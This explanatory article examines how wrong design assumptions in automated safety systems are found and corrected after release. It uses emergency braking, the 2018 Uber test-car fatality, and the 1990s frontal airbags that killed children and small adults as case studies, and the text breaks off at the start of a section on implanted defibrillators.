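# Correcting Wrong Design Assumptions in Automated Safety Systems After Deployment

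## Design assumptions, activation errors and the means of correction

An automated safety system measures something about its surroundings, compares the measurement with a rule for recognising danger, and acts without waiting for a person to decide. Examples include airbags, implanted defibrillators, automatic brakes, software that alerts hospital staff when a patient may be getting worse, and software that diverts a chatbot's conversation when a user mentions suicide. The action may be physical or only a message. Designers set the rule before the system is in general use, so they have to rely on many assumptions. When an assumption is wrong, the first sign is often an injury, and by then the product may already be in millions of cars or computers.

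Automatic emergency braking shows how the parts work together. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the eCFR (the continuously updated online text of US federal regulations), defines it as a system that detects an imminent collision in or near the car's path and controls the brakes to avoid or soften the collision. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, made the technology compulsory in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, which describes how it works. Sensors measure the distance to the object ahead and how fast the gap is closing. If a crash looks imminent, the car warns the driver. If the driver does nothing, the car brakes, and if the driver brakes too gently, the car adds force.

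### Four kinds of design assumption

A design assumption is something the designers took to be true about people, hazards, surroundings or the system itself that the system's safety depends on. Engineers write some of these down and hold many others without noticing. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (2015), Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, wrote out the assumptions behind TCAS, the device on airliners that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid them.

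Some design assumptions concern who comes within the system's reach, how large or frail they are, and where they sit or walk. Early frontal airbags, for example, killed some of the children and small adults in front of them. Other assumptions concern which measurable signal indicates the danger. TCAS relies on radio signals from the transponders of other aircraft, so an aircraft without a working transponder does not appear on the pilots' display and prompts no instruction, however close it comes.

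Designers also make assumptions about how people will respond and what the system's own actions will do. The TCAS documents contain the assumption that the other aircraft will not make an abrupt manoeuvre that defeats the escape. An instruction to descend might help an aircraft avoid another but send it into a hillside, or distract the pilots from another cockpit warning. Leveson lists both among the hazards that TCAS itself could create.

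One accident can involve several of these at once. In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigated, the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design did not allow for jaywalkers. Instead, it switched between labelling her a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated her as stationary and could not reliably recognise the danger to her.

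ATG's assumption about jaywalkers was wrong on the first day of testing. Other assumptions are true at first but later become false, and Leveson's method is meant to catch both kinds. The designers of TCAS, for example, provided for up to 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile because they expected that traffic might reach that density by 1990 and would not exceed it for the next 20 years. They also assumed that no commercial aircraft flies faster than 600 knots, so that two of them approach each other at 1,200 knots at most. A new, faster kind of commercial aircraft could make that assumption false without any change to TCAS. Safety depends on the surroundings, so a system can become dangerous while every part works as before. Leveson illustrates this in *Safety-III* with a gun that is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded mall, but safe to fire only in the desert.

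The distinction matters for prevention. Better analysis before release might have found the jaywalker problem, but no analysis in the 1980s could have established the traffic density of 2010. Somebody has to keep checking assumptions of that sort, which is the purpose of the methods for recording and tracking them.

### False, missed and harmful activation

A false activation occurs when the system acts without a danger of the kind it was built for, as when a car brakes hard on an empty road. A missed activation occurs when the danger is present and the system fails to act. A harmful activation occurs when the system acts in the situation its designers intended, but the action itself injures someone, as when an airbag opens in a real crash and breaks a child's neck. Leveson treats control actions that come too early or too late, or that stop too soon or last too long, as separate types of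 unsafe control. For the person in danger, though, an action that comes too late to help amounts to a missed activation.

The trigger threshold, the value of a measured signal at which the system acts, sets the balance between false and missed activations. Suppose a car brakes when the time left before impact falls below some limit. At 80 km/h the car covers 11 metres in half a second, and even very hard braking, at 1 g, needs about 25 metres to stop it. A limit of half a second would therefore be too short to prevent many crashes. With a limit of four seconds, the car would brake for parked vans that the driver was about to steer around. Limits in between produce some of each error, because a harmless approach and a deadly one can produce the same sensor readings at the moment of decision.

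Suppose, for example, that one detector is run at two settings on 100,000 events, 100 of which are dangerous. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous events that the detector reacts to.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless events that trigger it | 1% | 0.1% |
| Dangerous events caught | 99 | 90 |
| Dangerous events missed | 1 | 10 |
| False activations | 999 | about 100 |
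| Share of actions that were warranted | 9% | 47% |

At the lower threshold, the detector catches 99% of dangerous events and acts on only 1% of harmless ones, yet 91% of its activations are mistakes. This is because danger is rare, so 1% of 99,900 harmless events is far more than 99% of 100 dangerous ones. Raising the threshold removes about 899 false activations and adds 9 misses, so it is better only if one miss does less harm than about 100 false activations. If a miss means a death and a false activation is a beep, the lower threshold is far better. The choice is much less clear if a false activation is a hard stop in front of a lorry.

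The percentages also depend on where the detector is used. If 1,000 of every 100,000 events are dangerous, half of the low-threshold version's actions are warranted (990 warranted and 990 unwarranted). If only 10 are dangerous, the share falls to about 1% with the same detector. An accuracy figure therefore rests on an unstated assumption about how common the danger is.

The sum treats the two errors as independent, which is optimistic. Leveson mentions operators who turn off safety devices to work more efficiently, and repeated false activations give people a reason to do so. A threshold low enough to catch nearly everything on a test track may catch less in practice if false activations lead people to disable the system.

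When a safety system's action injures a certain kind of person, correcting this harmful activation requires changing the action or keeping it away from the people it hurts. A higher threshold reduces those injuries only by withholding the action more often, including from people it would have saved.

US regulators and carmakers are now arguing over how readily emergency brakes should activate. The standard requires a car to avoid touching a stopped vehicle from speeds up to 80 km/h without driver braking, and up to 100 km/h when the driver also brakes. Automotive News' *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say* (2024) reported that the carmakers' trade alliance, Honda, Nissan, Volkswagen and the supplier Bosch, among others, considered the test speeds and requirements too strict and expected them to cause more mistaken braking. NHTSA anticipated the problem, and the eCFR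 text also limits false activation. In the prescribed test, automatic braking may not raise peak deceleration by 0.25 g or more above what manual braking would produce. The test equipment includes a steel plate like those road crews lay over trenches, which a car can safely drive across.

The carmakers' prediction calls for some caution because they would have to pay for better sensors. But a track test cannot refute it. Testers run the trials on dry, uniform pavement, without rain or fog and never towards a low sun, and false activations in traffic may well come from the very clutter that the track lacks. The requirement applies only to vehicles built from September 2029, so the field evidence needed to settle the question will be slow to arrive.

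An over-correction removes one harm but creates or enlarges the opposite one, and the Uber car had a feature of this kind. ATG worried that its software would detect hazards that didn't exist and cause extreme manoeuvres. It therefore added "action suppression", which delayed braking for one second after the software detected an emergency, while the software checked the hazard or the human operator took over. In Tempe the software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, so only 0.2 seconds remained when the suppression ended. Even then the design did not call for hard braking, because ATG had ruled out full braking just to reduce the severity of a crash the car could no longer avoid. The car was travelling at 43 mph when the suppression began and 39 mph just before it hit the pedestrian.

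The delay was only part of the cause. By the time the software recognised the emergency, it could not avoid the woman without braking harder than ATG allowed. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, and that ATG's inadequate assessment of safety risks contributed. Still, braking during the one-second delay would have reduced the speed of the impact, and ATG had added the delay to guard against false alarms.

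### Why testing misses rare harms

Suppose each activation has a one-in-a-million chance of injuring someone. The chance of seeing no injury in n activations is then (1 − 1/1,000,000)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one injury, that figure has to fall to 5%, which takes about three million activations. For any rare harm, the number of activations needed is about three divided by the probability of harm per activation.

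Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons that when a complication has not occurred in n patients, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n (for n above 30). A surgeon who has done 300 operations without the complication can therefore rule out, at that confidence level, only a rate above 1%. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) restated the rule to say that if none of n patients suffered the event, three cases among the next n would still be quite possible.

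For road vehicles, the test distances become impractical. *Driving to Safety*, a study by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. To measure a similar death rate to within 20%, the developer would have to observe 96 deaths over about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years.

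A product therefore reaches the public with some of its harms unknown, as medicines also do. Onakpoya (2017), in *Rare adverse events in clinical trials*, notes that a new medicine's full balance of benefits and harms is usually unknown when regulators approve it, and urges investigators to report even single rare events so that others can pool them across trials.

A designer who knows which users are at risk can sometimes test with far fewer activations than the formula suggests. If a device injures one in 10,000 of the small adults it acts on and nobody else, and small adults are 1% of its users, the injury rate across all users is one in a million. A random sample would need three million activations to reveal it, but a trial on small adults alone (or on dummies and simulations that represent them well) would need 30,000. A mistake about who will be exposed therefore makes the device more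 dangerous and also makes tests less likely to reveal the danger.

Calculated probabilities are a poor substitute for trials. Leveson cites the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries, for which engineers had assumed one dangerous event in 10 million flight hours. Two happened in the first 52,000. She argues that such estimates tend to leave out operator error, bad decisions and software, for which nobody has good probabilities. A period without losses can also mislead people. In *Safety-III*, Leveson observes that they come to believe the risk has fallen, although only their perception has changed, and that this confidence may make them less careful.

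### What experience in use can reveal

Evidence about a safety system improves after release, but the harm it causes is easier to see than the harm it prevents. Someone injured by an airbag or a brake can be identified and perhaps has a lawyer, while someone saved by one usually has a minor crash or none, and often does not know that anything was prevented. NHTSA's estimate that its braking rule will save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year is a statistical projection, and no one will ever be able to identify the 362 people. Analysts can detect prevented harm only by comparing groups, such as cars with and without the system. NHTSA cites estimates of this general kind from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which show a 50% reduction in front-to-rear crashes with automatic braking and a 25 to 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes with the pedestrian version.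 Without such figures, a safety system can look worse than it is, and pressure builds to weaken or remove it. A manufacturer can also make the opposite mistake, using a large projected benefit to justify doing nothing for actual victims.

Incident reports alone also cannot give a failure rate, which Kalra and Paddock write as the failures observed divided by the miles driven. A product with 40 complaints and a million users has a lower complaint rate (4 per 100,000) than one with 10 complaints and 100,000 users (10 per 100,000). The NTSB found that ATG's cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, excluding the fatal one, and that in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. Unnecessary braking can cause rear-end collisions, but the count does not show how many of the 25 began that way. Without the mileage, it also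 does not show whether 25 is a high number.

Crash counts may be too low. Kalra and Paddock mention an estimate that official US figures miss 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes, so a company that reports even the most minor crashes of its driverless cars will look bad compared with human drivers, who don't. The rate of false activations is even harder to measure, because it should be calculated per harmless event the system encountered, and hardly anyone records those events.

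Injury reports are useful even without a denominator, such as the total number of activations. A proper investigation of a single injury can prove that a design assumption is false, and usually shows how. But without a denominator, regulators cannot tell how often the harm happens or whether a correction has made it rarer.

### The means of correction

The quickest remedy is often parameter control, which means changing thresholds, delays or force without redesigning the system. If the product accepts software updates, a new value can reach every unit within days. However, changing a threshold alone reduces either false or missed activations at the expense of more of the other, and the people who set it may have reasons other than safety. At the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, managers switched off the refrigeration that kept a toxic chemical cool, most likely to save money. Leveson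 recounts that staff then raised the high-temperature alarm threshold to match, which removed the early warning before the gas release of 1984.

A user override lets the person affected, or the person in charge, stop, disable or reverse the automatic action. It works only if that person knows what is happening and has time to intervene. ATG treated the human operator as the main safeguard in an emergency, but gave her no alert when action suppression began. She had looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and she took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. If an override is too easy to use, people may switch the system off once and leave it off. For that reason, US carmakers may not fit a control that disables emergency braking under the 2029 standard, except in cases such as police vehicles and towing. The system must also return to its default setting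 each time the driver starts the car, with a narrow exception for off-road driving.

In a staged rollout, a company releases a system or a change to a small group first and widens the release only if the results are acceptable. This limits the damage from common faults but can miss rare ones. After 10,000 activations without an injury, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean 3,000 injuries over the next 10 million activations. The early group may also differ from everyone else, for instance if volunteers are younger or more attentive.

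Redesign changes the sensors, the logic or the action, and is the only remedy that can reduce both false and missed activations. After the Tempe crash, ATG changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed, and to brake as hard as the system's limits allowed even when braking could only make a collision less severe. But new designs bring new assumptions, and hardware changes take years to spread because they leave units already in use unchanged. A car built in August 2029 need not meet the US braking standard and may stay on the road for many years.

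A warning leaves the system unchanged and relies on people to behave differently. Getting a driver's attention is hard enough that the US standard requires a collision alert to have a pitch of at least 800 Hz and be 15 to 30 decibels louder than the noise in the car, and requires the car to turn down any music it is playing. A sticker or a letter from the manufacturer is easier to miss. Organisations ignore warnings too. Two years before the Bhopal disaster, an audit reported that many of the plant's safety devices were inoperable or inadequate, but Union Carbide did not make sure that anyone fixed them.

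Withdrawal means switching the system off or taking it out of use. It ends false and harmful activations at once but leaves people without automatic protection from the original danger. The Uber test car was a Volvo with factory-installed emergency braking that could avoid collisions with pedestrians, or make them less severe, at speeds up to 43 mph. ATG disengaged that system whenever ATG's software was driving.

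## Frontal airbags that killed children and small adults

A frontal airbag keeps the driver or front passenger from striking the steering wheel, dashboard or windscreen in a head-on crash. In the 1990s, as airbags became common in new American cars, some killed people in minor collisions they would otherwise have survived. Most of the dead were children, and many of the adults were short women. The airbags' deployment caused these deaths, so a more reliable crash sensor would not have prevented them.

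### How an airbag inflates and why it can kill

The bag lies folded in a module on the steering column or in the dashboard. *Airbag benefits, airbag costs* (Evans, 2004) explains that it inflates when sensors detect a frontal crash above a threshold, a sudden change in speed of about 10 mph (16 km/h). Detonators fire, and a chemical reaction produces high-pressure gas that forces the bag out. The bag must be full before the occupant moves forward much, so its surface reaches about 150 mph. At that speed it covers 10 inches (25 cm) in roughly four thousandths of a second.

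A frontal airbag cushions people who sit far enough back to meet it fully inflated, but it can hit someone already in the space it inflates into at up to 150 mph, even in a crash that might otherwise have thrown them against the dashboard at only 10 mph. In *Air Bag On-Off Switches* (1997), a rule that let some owners turn their airbags off, NHTSA wrote that the force is greatest in the first two or three inches of the bag's travel, which the agency called the risk zone.

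People get into that zone in ordinary ways. A rear-facing infant seat on the front passenger side keeps the baby's head close to the dashboard for the whole journey. A short driver may slide the seat forward to reach the pedals. An unbelted child slides towards the dashboard when the driver brakes hard before a crash, and is close to it when the bag inflates. Some drivers blacked out and slumped over the wheel. Engineers call these people "out of position".

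### A test built around an unbelted man

Airbags had to satisfy Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 208 (FMVSS 208), the US standard for protecting people inside a car during a crash. In 1984 the Department of Transportation amended it to require automatic protection, meaning an airbag or a seat belt that works without action by the occupant. According to *Special Crash Investigations*, NHTSA's 2010 review of the airbag deaths, an ordinary lap and shoulder belt cut a front-seat occupant's risk of death by 45%, but only 14% of drivers wore one in 1983.

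To protect the 86% of people who did not wear seat belts, an airbag had to stop an adult on its own. Manufacturers therefore had to crash cars into a barrier at up to 30 mph (48 km/h), with both belted and unbelted dummies, and keep the dummies' head and chest measurements within injury limits. The dummies represented an average-sized man.

Kinetic energy rises with mass and with the square of speed, so that man, at 77 kg and 30 mph, has about 35 times the energy of a 20 kg child at 10 mph. The standard left the bag's design to the manufacturers, and nearly all of them chose a single inflation level for every crash. The bag could therefore hit a child in a car-park collision with the force needed to restrain a man in a severe crash.

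FMVSS 208 also contained no test with a dummy the size of a small woman or a child, so a manufacturer could pass with an airbag that would kill a six-year-old leaning on the dashboard. NHTSA was still planning tests with these smaller dummies in November 1997.

### A known danger, badly estimated

Researchers had studied this danger long before airbags were common. *Airbag Effects on the Out-of-Position Child* (Patrick and Nyquist, 1972) reported experiments that used baboons of about a child's weight in place of children, in five positions. Patrick and Nyquist chose the out-of-position child because researchers had the least data on how much impact children can tolerate. Evans also cites a 1974 conference paper on a child standing in front of an inflating bag. General Motors (GM) sold about 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s, and two people died when those airbags struck them. One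 was an unbelted child thrown forward by braking.

The regulator also knew of the problem. When the Department of Transportation wrote the 1984 requirement, manufacturers raised the problem of out-of-position occupants. NHTSA replied with a list of remedies that the standard allowed but did not require, such as different ways of folding the bag and inflators that release gas in two stages.

So everyone in the field must have known that an airbag could harm a person in its path. The errors were about how many people would be in its path and how much the airbag would help everyone else. Evans quotes a 1977 government document that promised airbags would prevent 12,100 deaths, a figure he compares with the yearly toll. *The Safety Problem*, NHTSA's November 1996 tally, projected that airbags would save a little over 3,000 lives a year once every car and light truck had them. A danger to a few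 children looks more tolerable beside the larger number. Some supporters seem not to have seen any danger to children. Evans's website, Science Serving Society, shows the consumer advocate Ralph Nader at a July 1977 press conference, demonstrating an airbag simulator on an unbelted three-year-old.

It is harder to say who was responsible for the force of the bags. NHTSA maintained that neither airbags in general nor its standard was at fault for the deaths, because manufacturers had been free to build gentler designs and mostly had not. Its examples of gentler designs included GM's 1970s cars, which had two-stage inflators, and Mercedes-Benz passenger airbags that inflated at 12 mph for an unbelted passenger but only at 18 mph for a belted one.

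In *Statement on NHTSA's AirBag Rule* (1997), Joan Claybrook, president of the consumer group Public Citizen and a former head of NHTSA, said that some manufacturers had chosen airbags "with serious design flaws" while other designs had never harmed anyone. She wanted carmakers to publish each model's inflation force, trigger threshold and direction of travel. In Legal Reader, a participant in an NHTSA meeting recalls making the same point about direction. Top-mounted bags went up the windscreen first and reached the passenger larger and slower, whereas front-mounted bags came straight out of the dashboard. Orlando Weekly reported that a New York jury held Chrysler liable for the death of a five-year-old because the company had designed its airbags to inflate at unreasonably low speeds.

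The critics were right that designs differed, but one model's clean record is weak evidence that its airbag was safer. By November 1996 manufacturers had built about 27.3 million vehicles with passenger airbags, and those airbags had killed 31 children, or 1.1 per million vehicles. At that rate, a model with half a million vehicles and an average airbag would have had a 57% chance of killing no children. GM's experience also weakens NHTSA's case, since two people died in its fleet of only about 10,000 cars with two-stage inflators. And in 1997 NHTSA had to relax its unbelted test so that carmakers could weaken their airbags quickly, which suggests that the standard had been less permissive in practice than the agency claimed. Manufacturers could have done better under the old rules, but the test favoured powerful airbags and did not count the danger to children against them.

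### How investigators found the pattern

In 1991, NHTSA's Special Crash Investigations programme, which examines individual crashes in detail, confirmed the first death caused by a frontal airbag. It confirmed the first such death of a child in 1993. The investigators looked for deaths in crashes too mild to explain them. NHTSA reported that the vast majority of the cars were travelling at less than 15 mph when the airbag inflated, and that airbags had caused about 80% of the deaths investigated.

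The number of children killed by airbags rose from one in 1993 to five in 1994, eight in 1995 and 22 in 1996. Over the same period passenger airbags went from rare to standard equipment, with carmakers fitting them to 1.4 million vehicles of the 1993 model year and 10.8 million of the 1996 model year. Most of those vehicles were on the road before there were enough deaths to show a pattern.

The National Academies' *Expanding Airbags amid Public Outcry* (2026) recounts that NHTSA at first attributed the deaths to victims being unrestrained, until reports of belted children who had died disproved this. Of the 31 children in NHTSA's 1996 tally of deaths, 18 wore no belt, two wore the lap belt with the shoulder belt behind them, two wore both parts of the belt, and nine were infants in rear-facing seats. The explanation therefore fitted most of the older children, but the infants had died in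 seats meant to protect them. Of the 19 drivers killed by then, at least four were properly belted and had not blacked out, and ten were women no taller than 5 feet 2 inches.

Seat belts reduced the danger that airbags posed to children but did not eliminate it. Science Serving Society estimates that an airbag increased the risk of death by an average of 84% for an unbelted child and 31% for a belted one.

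The same tally shows why a single total for all airbags was misleading. NHTSA estimated that driver airbags had saved 1,500 people and killed 19, or 79 saved for each death. Passenger airbags had saved 164 and killed 32, or about five for each death. The agency calculated that if every vehicle had the airbags of 1996 and nobody changed their habits, passenger airbags would each year save 714 people aged 13 or over and kill 128 children.

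### 290 deaths and 27,000 lives saved

In its 2010 review, NHTSA attributed more than 290 deaths since 1990 to airbags inflating in minor or moderate crashes. It also estimated that frontal airbags had saved 27,022 people between 1987 and 1 July 2008, 22,126 of them drivers and 4,896 front passengers.

Investigators identified the 290 by examining individual crashes, while the 27,022 is a statistical estimate. Analysts compared vehicles with and without airbags and found that an airbag reduced a driver's risk of death by 31% in purely frontal crashes and 11% in all crashes. If 89 people die in seats with airbags, an 11% reduction implies that 100 would have died without them, so the airbags are estimated to have saved 11 lives.

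The estimate of lives saved is a net figure, because anyone killed by an airbag is already among the deaths in cars with airbags. Subtracting the 290 from it would count those deaths twice. The 290 is a minimum. Investigators could recognise an airbag death only when the crash was too mild to have killed anyone. Evans points out that about 40,000 people had died by mid-2003 in crashes where their airbags inflated, and he considers it absurd to think that the airbag killed none of them.

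Evans, who wanted the government to stop requiring airbags, goes further and doubts that they reduce deaths overall. He calculates that if people who trust their airbags drive 3% faster, 100 potentially fatal crashes become 113, and airbags that prevent 10% of the deaths still leave 102. The arithmetic is correct if fatal crashes rise with the fourth power of speed, as he assumes. But he concedes that nobody has measured such an increase in speed, so his calculation shows only how small an increase would cancel the benefit.

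### Switches, labels and a public campaign

NHTSA's first correction allowed drivers of some vehicles to override the passenger airbag. A rule of 23 May 1995 let manufacturers fit a switch for it in new vehicles with no rear seat, or with one too small for an infant seat. The driver of a pickup truck could turn the airbag off for a baby and on again for an adult. The agency calculated that the switches would do more good than harm only if people misused them less than 7% of the time.

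Earlier warnings had not been enough to prevent infant deaths. In December 1991, after its tests showed the danger, NHTSA advised parents not to put rear-facing seats in front of an airbag. A 1993 rule required a caution on sun visors, and from August 1994 infant seats had to have one too. The first infants died in 1995, and 12 had died by November 1997.

A rule of 27 November 1996 required bolder labels, including a temporary one on the dashboard and one on each rear-facing seat beside the baby's head. The wording caused months of argument. According to the National Academies, NHTSA proposed to warn about unbelted children and infants in rear-facing seats, which repeated its early explanation of the deaths. Parents whose children had died wanted a label telling people not to seat any child in front. Officials worried that this would frighten people away from airbags altogether, but they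 conceded the main point, and the label read "Children can be killed or seriously injured by the airbag."

A warning prescribed by the government can also prevent a manufacturer from adding its own. In the New York case, the judge ruled that Chrysler could not have added to the prescribed text.

The labels were part of a larger campaign. In January 1996 NHTSA, the NTSB and the National Safety Council brought together more than 180 safety specialists. Carmakers, airbag suppliers and insurers were among those who pledged almost $10 million. The campaign urged parents to put children in the back seat and pressed states to pass "primary" belt laws, which let police stop a car solely because someone in it is unbelted.

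### Weaker airbags

On 19 March 1997 NHTSA changed the test that had favored powerful airbags. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (1997) describes the change as a temporary alternative to crashing a car into a barrier with unbelted dummies. Manufacturers could use a sled, which subjects the vehicle to a standard pattern of deceleration lasting 125 milliseconds. A weaker airbag could pass this test, so carmakers could reduce the power without waiting for new technology. Many did so in their 1998 models by using less gas-producing propellant. Some also changed the folding, added vents or moved the bag further from the occupant.

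Weakening the airbags in new cars was a form of parameter control. Carmakers had asked for the change, and Time quoted a Chrysler spokesman as saying that every automaker in the world supported it. The fear was over-correction, since an airbag gentle enough for a child might let a large unbelted man hit the steering wheel. Evans predicted in 2004 that weaker airbags would very likely reduce the overall benefit.

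Later crash data mostly contradict him. An expert group called the Blue Ribbon Panel oversaw several years of research on the question, funded by the carmakers' trade alliance. One study that the panel sponsored compared deaths in frontal crashes from 1998 to 2004 between vehicles of model years 1994 to 1997, which had the original airbags, and vehicles of model years 1998 to 2004 that manufacturers had certified with the sled test. Drivers in the newer group had 0.89 times the risk of death of those in the older group (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.08), and the ratio for front passengers was also 0.89 (0.74 to 1.07). These results make an overall increase in risk of more than about 8% unlikely, though they do not prove that the newer vehicles were safer for adults.

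Averages can hide harm to the people thought to be at risk. *An Overview of Frontal Air Bag Performance* (2008), the panel's summary, found no sign of the predicted overall loss of protection. However, it could not rule out a somewhat higher risk of death for some unbelted drivers in 1998 and 1999 models, and it found some evidence of more serious chest injuries among unbelted drivers. These two reservations deserve particular attention because the carmakers who paid for the research had wanted the change.

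The reduction in force was also smaller than planned. NHTSA had predicted a 20 to 35% cut in power, but when it measured the new airbags, peak pressure had fallen by 13 to 16% and the rate at which pressure rose by 24 to 30%. The crash data therefore show that this moderate reduction did little harm to adults overall, but they don't show what a larger reduction would have done.

### Switches on request

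Weaker airbags in new cars did not help people who already owned older cars. US law forbids dealers and repair shops to disable required safety equipment, so a short driver could not simply have a mechanic disconnect the airbag. Time reported that worried motorists made up to 500 calls a day to NHTSA, and the Southeast Missourian's *Air bag switch not for everyone* reported about 7,000 letters asking for permission to disconnect airbags.

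In January 1997 NHTSA proposed to let any owner have an airbag deactivated after reading a brochure and signing a form. Members of the public, the NTSB and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supported letting owners choose, and a survey for the institute found that 67% of people would like a switch for the passenger airbag. Most companies and organisations that commented opposed the proposal. GM argued that the most safety-conscious drivers would be the most likely to turn their airbags off. Since these drivers wear belts, an airbag posed little danger to them, and they would be giving up its protection needlessly.

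The final rule of 21 November 1997 was narrower. Dealers and repair shops could install a switch worked by a key, with a light to show when the airbag was off, but only for owners who had permission from NHTSA. There were four risk groups:

- people with certain medical conditions
- drivers who could not sit with their breastbone 10 inches from the airbag cover
- infants who had to travel in front
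- children aged 1 to 12 who had to travel in front

The owner certified on a form that they had read the brochure and that they, or someone who used the vehicle, belonged to one of these groups. NHTSA then sent a letter of authorisation.

Accounts of the approval process differ. The National Academies describe applicants supplying documents to prove their need and experts reviewing each case. The rule, however, relied on the owner's word. NHTSA said that it expected honest answers, reserved the right to investigate, and planned to produce the authorisation letters by computer. The CDC notice *Approval of Installation of Air Bag On-Off Switches For Certain Motor-Vehicle Owners* likewise said that owners who certified that they belonged to a risk group could request and receive authorisation. Doctors helped to define the medical conditions at a conference in July 1997, but they did not decide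 individual drivers' cases there.

Evans thought it wrong that a short woman had to ask the government for permission to remove a device known to increase her risk. NHTSA answered that most short drivers could protect themselves by wearing a belt and moving the seat back, and would then be safer with the airbag. The institute's survey supports NHTSA on the number of people affected, since only about 5% of female drivers normally sat within 10 inches of the airbag. But Evans's objection still holds for drivers who could not move back.

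Installers had to return a form to NHTSA after fitting each switch, so the agency could count them. But its 2010 review gives no total for requests or installations, so readers can't tell from it whether disconnections became as common as feared. In its proposal to revise the rule, NHTSA reported an average of 58 requests a year between 2015 and 2017, when most cars had newer airbags (Federal Register, 2024).

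For that proposal, NHTSA assumed 10.3% of adult passengers would travel with a switch wrongly set to off. If misuse was as common in the 1990s, the factory-fitted switches of 1995 would have failed the agency's 7% test, although the two figures may not measure exactly the same thing.

### Airbags that sense the occupant

A rule of 12 May 2000 addressed the original mistake by requiring "advanced" airbags, which adjust to the occupant or stay folded, beginning with 2003 models. All new light vehicles had to comply by 1 September 2007, according to NHTSA's 2010 review. The 2024 proposal gives September 2010 for the full phase-in, probably because it includes a second stage of requirements.

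The new tests cover a range of people instead of only the average man. Vehicles now have to pass barrier crashes with dummies of an average man and of a woman 5 feet tall weighing 110 pounds, both belted and unbelted. On the passenger side, they also have to pass stationary tests with dummies of a one-year-old, a three-year-old and a six-year-old in several positions. To pass these child tests, most vehicles use suppression, in which sensors in the seat detect a child and keep the bag from inflating. About 5% of vehicles rely entirely on low-risk deployment, in which the bag inflates gently enough to keep the child dummies within injury limits.

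Suppression depends on a new design assumption, that the sensor can tell a child from an adult, and early sensors sometimes could not. The National Academies report that some turned the airbag off after the owner fitted a seat cover, which would have left an adult passenger without protection in a crash. Sensors meant to prevent harmful activations could therefore also prevent necessary ones. Evans foresaw a similar error in sensors that measure weight, which might leave the airbag on for a short, heavy driver and turn it off for a tall, thin one.

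The field evidence for advanced airbags is nevertheless strong. Neither the 2010 review nor the 2024 Federal Register notice records a confirmed child death from an airbag certified to the new requirements. NHTSA still wants to keep the option of a switch for a few people whom the sensors may not protect. These include infants in vehicles that use low-risk deployment and police officers whose cars carry equipment that an airbag could drive into them.

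### Why the deaths fell

Deaths caused by airbags peaked at 52 in 1997, 31 of them children, and fell to two in 2007 and one in 2008. Several corrections overlapped in those years, but their effects can be roughly separated using the records.

The campaign to move children out of the front seat clearly worked. In 1996, 78% of parents in a survey thought a child of eight or under could safely ride in front of an airbag, and by 2002 only 18% did. NHTSA also checked behaviour, using records of 363,579 children in crashes in Florida, Maryland and Utah. The table compares the change in where children sat with the change in airbag deaths.

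| Age | In front seat, 1995 | In front seat, 2001 | Fall in share in front | Fall in airbag deaths, 1995–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 26% | 8% | 69% | about two-thirds |
| 4–7 | 33% | 19% | 42% | half |
| 8–12 | 39% | 35% | 10% | only a little |

Changes in seating don't fully explain the fall in deaths, even though the last two columns match closely, because passenger airbags became far more common in those years. Evans reports that the share of front passengers with an airbag rose from 3% in 1994 to 50% in 2002. If the number of airbags had only tripled, a 69% fall in the share of small children in front would have left deaths almost unchanged. The danger to each child who still sat in front of an airbag must therefore also have fallen a great deal.

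Redesign is the most likely reason. In the comparison of frontal crashes from 1998 to 2004, front-seat passengers aged four and under had a 65% lower risk of death in vehicles with sled-certified airbags than in those with the original airbags. The move of children to the back seat cannot explain this difference, because all these children were in the front seat and the crashes happened in the same years. Greater use of belts and child seats in the newer vehicles, and other changes to the vehicles, may explain some of it.

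Belts contributed less to the decline. National belt use rose from 68% in 1994 to 84% in 2009, which halved the share of people travelling unbelted. More than 80% of those killed by airbags had been unbelted or improperly restrained. If deaths in that group had also halved, the total would have dropped by about 40%, far less than the fall from 52 to one. Belts also could not protect a baby in a rear-facing seat against the dashboard.

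The redesigned airbags reached the public only as people replaced their cars. Nearly 90% of the deaths occurred in vehicles built before 1998, and a software recall could not make their airbags less forceful. The remedies for these older vehicles were warning labels, seat belts, seating children in the back and, for a few owners, a switch to turn the airbag off. The change in parents' habits was especially valuable because it protected children in old cars as well as new ones. The three people killed by airbags in 2007 and 2008 were all in vehicles that predated the advanced designs. People replace cars so slowly that NHTSA expected 8% of vehicles on the road in 2020 to still have no driver airbag.

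## Implanted defibrillators that shocked too soon

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) monitors the heartbeat through wires and stops dangerous rhythms with rapid pacing or an electric shock. Doctors can change its settings for as long as the patient carries it, whereas an airbag's force is fixed at the factory. From the early 1980s until about 2010, doctors set ICDs to act within seconds because they believed delay could kill. Trials then showed that many of these treatments were unnecessary and patients did at least as well when the device waited longer before acting.

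### How an ICD classifies and treats a rhythm

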